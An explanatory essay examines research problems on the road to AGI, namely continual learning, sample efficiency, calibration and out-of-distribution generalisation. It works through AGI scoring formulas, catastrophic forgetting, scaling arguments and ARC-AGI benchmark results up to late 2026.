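Whether AGI needs continual learning depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, and such an adult remembers what happened last week, so their definition requires it. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, so researchers would have to find out which jobs require lasting memory and whether a substitute would do. The main substitute is a large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it fails on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated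 information. Their argument is good for the systems of 2025, but larger and cheaper windows would weaken it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own framework, since researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

Continual learning is also hard to separate from other capabilities. Burnell and colleagues note that learning and memory are difficult to test apart, although some failures clearly belong to one or the other. A model that never picks up the accountants' codes has failed to learn, while one that codes claims correctly on Monday but wrongly a month later has failed to remember. Continual learning also depends on sample efficiency. The accountants might correct the model five times, so a system that needs a thousand corrections won't learn from them, however good its memory is. Kriuk goes further and treats most of his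 seven problems as forms of a single one, the inability to adapt without human help.

Researchers can measure progress on continual learning with a delayed test of new and old skills, provided they first agree on what counts.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is much more doubtful about measurement. It compares hasty attempts to quantify scientific progress with defining happiness as how many times a person smiles in a day, and it recommends judging progress by reading the research. A dispute in the comments shows the difficulty of judging progress this way. One reader objected to the essay's claim that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems, citing OpenAI's o3 as evidence of at least some progress on generalisation and data efficiency. The model had reached human level on the first set of ARC puzzles, which require spotting a pattern from only a couple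 of examples. The essay's author answered that AI systems may have had a tiny amount of generalisation for years and may still have no more than that. The reader replied that o3 had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle but combined them into a single answer, and that GPT-3 couldn't have done the same with a trillion attempts.

Without an agreed measure, neither could show that the other was wrong. The essay is right that a bad measure can mislead a whole field. But a laboratory needs some measure of success to know when it has reached an intermediate target, so the essay's list is of limited use for choosing targets until someone supplies the tests.

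Calibration is much easier to measure. Researchers can collect all the answers a model gave with 80% confidence and check whether about 80% of them are right. Calibration is also fairly separate from accuracy, as in the example of the model that is right 60% of the time, so a laboratory could improve one without changing the other.

The case that AGI needs calibration is weaker. People are often overconfident, and a definition based on matching people can't reasonably require more than people manage. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could score 100% without stating how confident it was. Kriuk, by contrast, says any plausible AGI must know what it doesn't know. The accountants would want calibration even if AGI didn't require it, because it would help them decide which expense claims to check.

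Continual learning is therefore more likely than calibration to be necessary for AGI, but calibration would be a more manageable project. A laboratory interested mainly in AGI has more reason to choose continual learning, but it should expect to work on sample efficiency as well.

### How the scoring sets priorities

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their catalogue into a single AGI score by giving each of the ten abilities up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge and 7 for on-the-spot reasoning. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

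The paper also gives GPT-5's total as 58%, because its summary table awards 5 points for working memory where the detailed breakdown awards 4. The 4 points are 2 for text, none for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining different kinds of material, so a total of 57% is better supported. Different graders could also reach different totals, because the framework consists of task descriptions that people grade by hand. These results are for 2025 models and may not hold for Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

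Of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, 10 were for memory storage and 7 for speed. A laboratory trying to raise the total would look for the easiest points, and would have no special reason to start with storage. The smaller weights also have odd effects. Planning, tested by working out a 14-day trip around three cities, is worth 1 point, the same as drawing circles with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

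Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lowering p gives weak abilities more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. As p falls toward negative infinity, only the lowest score counts. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth.

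Fourati uses the version of GPT-5's scores that totals 58%. The nine scores other than storage multiply to about 0.0091:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0091

With the floor standing in for storage, the geometric mean is:

(0.0091 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.16, or 16%

Fourati then imagines a future model that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5:

(0.0091 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.55, or 55%

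The same improvement raises the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, from 58% to 61%. Raising speed from 30% to 60% would also add 3 points to the arithmetic mean, but it would raise the geometric mean only from about 16% to 17%. A laboratory using the arithmetic mean would therefore have no reason to prefer either project, while one using the geometric mean would choose storage.

Much of the jump from 16% to 55% comes from setting the floor at one millionth, though. That figure isn't a measurement of GPT-5's memory, and no test of this kind could distinguish it from one hundredth. Because of the tenth root, every tenfold increase in the floor multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.26. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5 would score about 39% before any improvement, and raising storage to 30% would add about 16 points instead of nearly 40. Storage would still be the better project, since the same rise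 in speed would add only about 3 points. The geometric mean is useful for ranking these two projects, but the size of the gain it gives means very little. The disagreement over working memory matters much less than the choice of floor, because using 4 points instead of 5 lowers the 16% by less than one point.

Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 to avoid relying on a single value of p, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. That average also depends on the floor, and a floor of 1% would raise GPT-5's figure to about 36%. Fourati defends the 24% figure by noting that it is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the second set of ARC puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the model version. But the average and the ARC scores measure different things on different scales, so there is no particular reason to expect them to match, and a 1% floor would have put them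 further apart.

The more basic issue is whether one missing ability holds back the rest. Fourati cites research in which limits on people's working memory or processing speed constrain their reasoning and learning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, although their own total score is a plain sum, and cite findings that many AI capabilities rise with training computation. The weakest-part view is convincing for tasks that need every ability at once, but many tasks don't. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words, so its auditory processing score falls from 60% to about 1% when Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability. For an accountancy firm that wants to dictate expense claims, 60% is the more informative figure.

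The choice of tests can matter even more than the formula. Fourati also calculates a score of 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 24% for GPT-5, but the two scores come from different tests. Gemini 3 Pro's is based on 17 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and image understanding, and none of them tests whether a system remembers anything from one session to the next. Gemini 3 Pro could have had the same memory gap as GPT-5 without losing a point for it. Fourati warns that no such percentage can meaningfully represent progress towards AGI when the tests leave out essential abilities such as continual learning.

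## Learning from little data and learning after release

The accountants want a model that can store what it learns for later sessions, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. To learn on the job, a model would need sample efficiency as well as memory.

Sceptics of dedicated research point to in-context learning as the answer to both problems. They argue that if sessions become long enough and models use them well enough, it won't matter that training took a vast amount of text or that the weights never change afterwards.

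### How researchers measure the two capabilities

To compare sample efficiency, researchers fix a score and count the data each learner needs to reach it:

sample efficiency of A relative to B = data B needs ÷ data A needs

If model A correctly categorises 95% of expense claims after 50 examples and model B needs 5,000, A is 100 times as sample-efficient on that task. The ratio can change with the target score. It also depends on what each model knew beforehand, which is why Chollet counts prior knowledge separately.

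Continual learning takes at least two tasks. Researchers train a model on one task, record its accuracy, train it on another and then repeat the original test:

forgetting = accuracy on the old task before the new training − accuracy on it afterwards

If training a model on payroll lowers its accuracy at coding expenses from 95% to 60%, its forgetting is measured as 35 percentage points. A model with fixed weights would show no forgetting but wouldn't learn the new task, so researchers also report accuracy on that task.

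*Continual Learning*, a 2025 essay, adds that a system can save and retrieve its experiences without getting any better at its work. The accountants' model has remembered something if it looks up the code for train tickets, but it has learned if it can then code ferry tickets correctly without help.

### The gap between people and models

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million.) The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are word fragments.

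10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require 200 trillion training tokens. Either way the gap is huge, but it compares only how much each learner took in, and the two don't reach the same performance. Nobody acquires a model's breadth of knowledge from 200 million words. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive remarks that a model has more knowledge of samurai, baseball and electronics than he does.

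The BabyLM challenge comes closer to a fair comparison. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child encounters by the age of 13, and the organisers test the models on grammar and language understanding. In the first round in 2023, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. Most of the extra text probably teaches models facts and skills, on which the BabyLM models would do badly.

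Patel's count also leaves out what people see, hear and touch. He accepts that including it would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the ratio to somewhere between 100 and 10,000, but he replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a good reply about vision, which supplies most of the sensory data. He is less convincing when he adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, because signed conversation is language too.

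The comparison also leaves out evolution. Patel argues that the genome is far too small for a baby to inherit the equivalent of a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each (he says 3 gigabytes), while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning rule and drives such as curiosity that direct a child's attention. Amodei places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, because a network starts from random weights while a brain starts with its regions already connected to the senses. He calls the gap a genuine puzzle and guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

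Patel's driving example is weaker. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he claims that even if all 16 earlier years count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would take only about 70 times as long, although it also trains on billions of simulated miles. The network in a car must also fit on a small onboard computer, and small networks need more data.

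Patel's best argument is about learners who already have an education. A programmer can learn another programming language without a large team of teachers, but developers hire hundreds of specialists to teach a trained model each new skill, such as polishing Word files or drafting securities filings. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt, according to a guess in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At that rate, a thousand attempts at one task would produce a billion tokens, five times what Patel thinks a person reads and hears by adulthood.

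### What size and better training can do

Larger models learn more from the same text, so size might close the gap. Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion weights and the human brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He tests the idea with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

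N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and A and B are constants. A larger model can shrink only the term containing N. When developers divide their computing budget between size and data in the best way, that term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove it completely, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returned to where it started:

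old data ÷ new data = 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, far short of 50,000. His conclusion that size alone can't close the gap is reasonable, but the formula describes models of up to 16 billion weights, and extending it to infinitely large models is a guess. Loss measures average skill at predicting text, so it may not indicate how many examples a model needs to learn a firm's expense codes.

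Researchers have had some success by aiming at data efficiency itself. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They find pairs of related documents in a training collection, train a model to write one document in each pair from the other, and use it to generate new documents from the whole collection. They trained models of 3 billion and 6 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens of mixed real and generated text. These models did better than models trained repeatedly on the real text alone, and their question answering improved by up to about 60% as much as it would have with 20 times as much original text. The method needs extra computation to generate the new documents.

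Before ordinary language training, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on grids of cells, with no human text. The cells change according to a hidden rule, which differs for each sequence. About 160 million tokens of this material made the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and helped more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Both results improve sample efficiency, but the gains are tiny compared with Patel's ratio.

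The largest gain so far in learning from little data was a by-product of training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to predict text. OpenAI didn't separately train it to learn from examples. With a few worked sums in its prompt, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, compared with 34% without them. A version about a thirteenth of its size got less than 10% right, even with worked sums. GPT-3's training text included plenty of arithmetic, though, so the examples may have shown it which task to do without teaching it to add. Amodei recalls an early model that was given a list of house sizes and prices, with numbers it had never seen, and continued the list by roughly working out the trend. That looks more like learning, although he admits that the model didn't do it very well.

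### Why new training erases old skills

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training the network on something new overwrites the old values of those weights. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago and called it catastrophic forgetting because the loss of earlier learning is so sudden.

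A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens:

answer = (first weight × first input) + (second weight × second input)

Both weights start at 0. In the old task both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2, so training raises the weights equally until each is 1. In the new task the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 3. The network outputs 1. Because the second input is 0, changing the second weight can't reduce the error, so training raises only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it outputs 3 + 1 = 4.

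It could have done both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer each time, but nothing in the new training data would push the second weight down. In a language model, each weight can contribute to many skills, so training on payroll rules can damage expense coding in the same way.

### Ways to keep old skills

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If training alternates between the two tasks above, the weights settle at 3 and −1. Developers of language models similarly blend old data into new training. This takes more computation as the old data grows, and the developers have to keep that data, which is awkward if the model learned a skill from a client's confidential files.

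Researchers can also protect the weights that matter most to old skills. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and adds a penalty for moving it. The method doesn't need to reuse the old data. In the small network, both weights matter equally to the old task. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of the new task, the first weight stops halfway, at 2, and the second stays at 1. The network outputs 3 on the old task and 2 on the new one, so it gets both wrong. A large network has more spare weights, which usually allow a better compromise, but each task it learns leaves fewer of them.

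A third remedy is to add capacity by fixing the old weights and training new ones beside them. The small network could gain a third weight, with a value of 2, that it uses only for the new task, but it would need a signal indicating which task it was doing. The usual version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of a fixed model. Transformer compares an adapter's size to a short phone video's and notes that the method works for small updates but can't handle larger changes of skill. Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed and adds a small memory network that changes its own weights during use when it receives surprising input.

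*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, develops this idea with several levels of memory that update at different speeds, and applies it in a language model called Hope. The paper reports experiments on continual learning and on turning a trained model into a continual learner. It also measures how extra memory levels affect three tests that require a model to find items in a long text or answer questions about medical records and research papers. The model has these documents in its input during the tests, so the results are weak evidence about whether it would remember an expense code next month.

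Another targeted result comes from *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Dohare, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and colleagues. They trained a network on thousands of image tasks in turn. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level of a much simpler linear network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives new random weights to the units (the network's basic elements) that contribute least. With it, the network kept learning new tasks well.

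This experiment measured whether a network could still learn, but didn't retest it on old tasks to see what it had forgotten. Sutton now claims that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. That claim goes well beyond the 2023 result. Restarting a unit that looks useless might even erase an old skill that the network rarely uses.

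General progress has also helped with forgetting, although nobody was aiming at that problem. In 2022 Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported that image networks with extensive pre-training forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that forgetting decreased further as the models and their pre-training data grew. The evidence for language models is less encouraging. Transformer mentions findings that larger ones may forget more, so a laboratory can't safely assume that its next model will be easier to update.

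### Whether a long session can replace learning

The case against working on either capability starts with the cost of training. Patel sets it out fairly in his second essay of June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before disagreeing with it. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, it adds 10 cents to each. A model can therefore be worth training even if it has to read every public program on the internet before writing one, though a person who needed that much training never would be. Patel accepts that this works for common tasks, including much of what accountants do.

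The money argument is about sample efficiency during training. To replace learning after release, the model's context window also has to hold what an employee would learn on the job. Amodei describes in-context learning as a slightly weaker, shorter-term version of human on-the-job learning, and estimates that a million tokens can amount to days or weeks of it. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, an eight-hour day comes to 16,000 words, and six months of work comes to about 2 million words, or somewhat under 3 million tokens. Several companies already offer windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer. So six months of an office worker's words nearly fit, although screens and video would take far more tokens.

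Even when the text fits, long sessions take up a lot of expensive memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them as it writes. Users also report that models perform worse when the context is very long. Amodei considers both to be engineering problems. He suggests that models may perform worse because they were trained on short contexts and then served with long ones, and that developers could fix this by training on longer contexts.

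He also has some evidence from programming. He tells Patel that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that their coding model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it gets what it needs by reading the existing code. Patel replies that programming is unusual because so much of what a new employee has to learn is already in the code. What the accountants know is only partly written down. A model could read every claim they coded last year, but it wouldn't find the reason a partner once allowed an exception if nobody recorded it.

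Patel has tried for years to build tools that pick the best clips from his interviews, and he rates their work at about seven out of ten. He could explain to a human editor what was wrong and expect better work the next month, but he has found no lasting way to coach a model. He asks Amodei when an AI will match an editor with six months' experience of his show, and Amodei guesses one to three years, with about even odds. Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough on their own, and sees a good chance that developers will also solve continual learning within a year or two.

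### Skills that offer little practice

Patel mainly replies that models can't get enough practice at much of what people learn at work. Reinforcement learning works well on programming because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same broken program and let each try to fix it. Being able to check the result isn't enough by itself. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop's website, yet models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. One reason, he argues, is that Amazon won't let a thousand copies of a model practise on its checkout page.

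Developers can build copies of websites, which Patel expects to solve the problem for computer use, but they can't do the same for an election or a court case. Results may take months, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. A system has to learn such work from a few real attempts, so Patel concludes that sample efficiency is necessary there.

This is a strong argument about training on those tasks, but it is weaker against the developers' bet that practice on many repeatable tasks will produce a general ability to learn within a session. Patel calls that an open empirical question. As evidence against the bet, he cites Amodei's explanation of why quality falls in long contexts. He takes it as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei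 was describing a mismatch that longer training contexts might remove.

Amodei's evidence for the bet isn't conclusive either. He points out that OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on a narrow set of fiction, generalised poorly, and that GPT-2 generalised better after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as developers add more kinds of task. The analogy is reasonable, but web text already covered a huge range of subjects, while the tasks developers can repeat and check leave out the ones Patel is worried about.

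A model could also practise in situations it predicts itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to predict what happens next in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved by practising inside those predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, without playing the real game during training, and did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. This weakens Patel's claim that a skill needs either a simulator built by hand or a learner as efficient as a person. But Minecraft follows fixed rules and can be played repeatedly to collect thousands of hours of recordings, which isn't possible for a one-time event such as a particular election.

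Patel also argues that lasting experience has to end up in the weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one practises once, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes get, he says, no student will play well on the first try. The example is a good argument against relying on short notes saved between an assistant's sessions. It is a weaker argument against relying on a very long context, which could keep the whole record of practice rather than a summary.

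His other reasons are more practical. A store of past sessions that grows with every user eventually takes too much computing power to consult, whereas storing experience in weights requires compressing it, which he thinks helps a model generalise. He also estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into running models for users, and none of that work currently improves the model. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, this may be the best reason to work on learning after release, since its customers' experience is data it can't buy. The laboratory would need customers' permission to use that data, and safety tests before release would no longer cover all of the model's later behaviour.

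### The state of both problems in late 2026

Predictions about continual learning have varied widely. Patel (2025) called its absence "a huge huge problem" and expected it to last for years. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning in a satisfying way during 2026. In August, Patel still treated it as a future development. The year or two in Amodei's estimate, counted from February 2026, has not yet passed.

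*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast a solution, because a score of zero gives no trend to extrapolate. This relies too heavily on one test, since experiments that measure forgetting directly show partial improvements. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, by contrast, that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume because of recent research. The methods still have to work at the size of a leading model, a condition the essay itself states.

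Sutton wants to start again from different foundations. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, another AI research company, to found Oak Lab. They want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe an agent must keep correcting its approximations because the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator. They aim to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the same power as a human brain.

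Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He also rejects the term "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual and a separate training phase is odd. By that standard, a laboratory that adds learning to a finished model is correcting a mistake in how it first built the model.

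Others have founded companies with similar aims. Fortune (2026) reports a $50 million first round for Adaption Labs, whose co-founder Sara Hooker argues that the next improvements will come from systems that adapt cheaply rather than from larger models. The article also lists Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded after leaving OpenAI, among the companies pursuing continuous learning. NeoCognition (2026) announced $40 million for agents that become specialists on the job by building a model of their workplace. Engram describes its models as "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. In November, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the largest of these investments. The funding shows that investors see promise in work on the problem, but it is not evidence that anyone has solved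 it.

The companies disagree about whether a model's weights have to change for it to learn new tasks. The German company kausable trains a model once on abstract patterns of cause and effect, then keeps its weights fixed and relies on it to learn new tasks from a handful of examples (Tech.eu, *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns*, 2026). The company is trying to improve in-context learning directly, while most developers expect to get it from general training.

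Trajectory sells something closer to what the accountants need now. Its customers connect an openly available model to their own software and collect feedback on the model's work, which Trajectory uses to retrain it, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Companies that make tools for lawyers and financial analysts already use it. An accountancy firm could have its expense codes built into the weights this way, but it would first have to collect enough corrections, and after each round of retraining it would have to check that the model could still do everything else.

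## Generalising beyond the training data, and calibration

A model that has learned the firm's expense codes will eventually be given a claim unlike any in its training data. If it can generalise out of distribution, it will still choose the right code. If it can't, the accountants need it to be calibrated, so that it reports low confidence and somebody checks the claim.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose the firm uses a model to sort restaurant bills into staff meals and client entertainment, which the tax rules treat differently. The model learned from last year's bills, 10% of which were client entertainment. Kriuk distinguishes four ways later data can differ from the training data.

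In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for each input doesn't. A model trained only on printed bills might start receiving photographs of handwritten ones from the firm's new client. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but bills of each kind look the same as before. If a sales company becomes a client, client entertainment might rise from 10% of bills to 50%. In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes. The tax authority might rule that lunch with a contractor now counts as client entertainment, so a bill the model coded correctly in March needs a different code in April. Adversarial shift comes from someone who wants the model to fail, such as an employee who describes a family dinner as a client meeting.

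With x for the bill and y for its code, the first three look like this:

- covariate shift: P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays the same
- label shift: P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays the same
- concept drift: P(y given x) changes

The firm can notice handwritten bills without knowing their correct codes, but it can't detect the new tax rule from the bills, because April's look exactly like March's. However intelligent the model is, it can't infer the rule from the bills alone. Someone has to tell it or correct it, so concept drift is partly a problem for continual learning.

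Shifts also differ in size. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, give the example of a system that has learned standard chess. Starting the pieces in random positions is a near shift, and switching to poker is a far one. They propose giving the system only 5 to 10 demonstration games to adapt. They also fitted standard models to a simple pattern with a stretch of data missing. The models' average squared error was about 0.01 where they had data. In the gap, it was 0.29 for a small neural network and 0.42 for a method based on decision trees, although a person could arguably fill in the pattern easily. These models had seen only the pattern, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, but the test is clean because the researchers knew exactly what the training data left out.

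### Why "out of distribution" is hard to establish

Outsiders rarely know what a leading model was trained on, because the data runs to trillions of tokens and the developer usually keeps it secret. Someone who invents a strange question can't tell whether a person asked something similar in a 2014 forum post that the model trained on. Publishing the data would only partly solve this. A search can find exact copies, but a translation, or the same puzzle with different numbers, may help a model just as much. Researchers haven't agreed on when two items stop being similar.

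Generated data make the problem worse. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could ask a model to invent tasks like those in a benchmark, solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train on the reasoning. After enough rounds, the developer would have millions of tasks, and nearly every hidden test task would resemble something in the training data, even though no test tasks had leaked.

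The foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks, believes this happened to the first two, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3. Given grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, the model reasoned about "green" and "magenta" squares and matched them to the numbers ARC uses for those colours. This strongly suggests that Gemini 3 had seen a good deal of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

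Chollet's safeguard, testing on tasks that developers can't know in advance, is not enough unless the tasks are also designed to differ from anything public.

### Two early tests of specialised methods

By 2020 researchers had invented many methods to help image classifiers cope with shifts, and two large comparisons tested whether they worked.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared specialised methods for generalising to new domains with ordinary training, which pools the training images and minimises the average error. Many of the specialised methods push a network towards features that look alike in every training domain. They used seven collections of images, each divided into several domains. One collection contained photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained networks on all the domains but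 one and tested them on the one left out. When every method used the same network and was tuned with the same care, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than about a percentage point on average. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, probably in part because they compared new methods with poorly tuned controls.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions, some artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others natural, such as new photographs collected separately. Models that are more accurate on the standard test usually do better on new photographs too, so the study predicted each model's score from its standard accuracy and counted only the excess, which it calls effective robustness. For example, if models that score 75% on the standard test typically score 63% on the new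 photographs, one that scores 68% has 5 points of effective robustness.

Most of the specialised methods did not improve robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to artificial changes rarely carried over to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which helped in several cases, although most of the performance gap remained.

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, took that exception much further. CLIP and a conventional network both scored 76.2% on the standard test. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network 25.2%, although nobody had trained CLIP specifically to handle sketches.

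But the web is full of sketches. In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained such models after removing images in the styles that the tests use, and found that a significant part of the performance had depended on those images. Broad training data had therefore partly removed the shift by adding the test styles to the training distribution. That is good enough for the accountants, who just need the model to read handwritten bills, but it should be less satisfying to somebody who wants a system to handle situations that have never occurred before.

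### What the ARC tasks require

The ARC benchmarks are the best-known attempt to test generalisation beyond the training data. In the first, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task takes people about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in each task, and people take about 300 seconds per task.

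Language models' scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on the public ARC tasks, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the testers used 100 private tasks to check for overfitting, which means learning the particular examples and not the skill. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

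ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to try things, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, so knowledge learned from text is of little direct use. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones and count for more in the score.

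For each completed level, a system's score depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25%. ARC Prize stops the system at five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%, and caps the bonus for using fewer actions than the human. An unfinished level scores zero. A total below 1% therefore means the system finished very few levels, and hardly any of the later ones.

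The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Some ordinary people can solve each game at first sight, though a typical person wouldn't solve them all. The human action count for each level also comes only from people who completed it.

### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. This and the following scores come from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games on which ARC Prize tests models through their developers' online services. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

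Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games on the same day, in a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

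TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

The higher figure is still informative. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% in the Standard harness. Poor retention of its own earlier work, rather than an inability to understand new games, was probably much of what held it back in the Standard harness. At its highest setting in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

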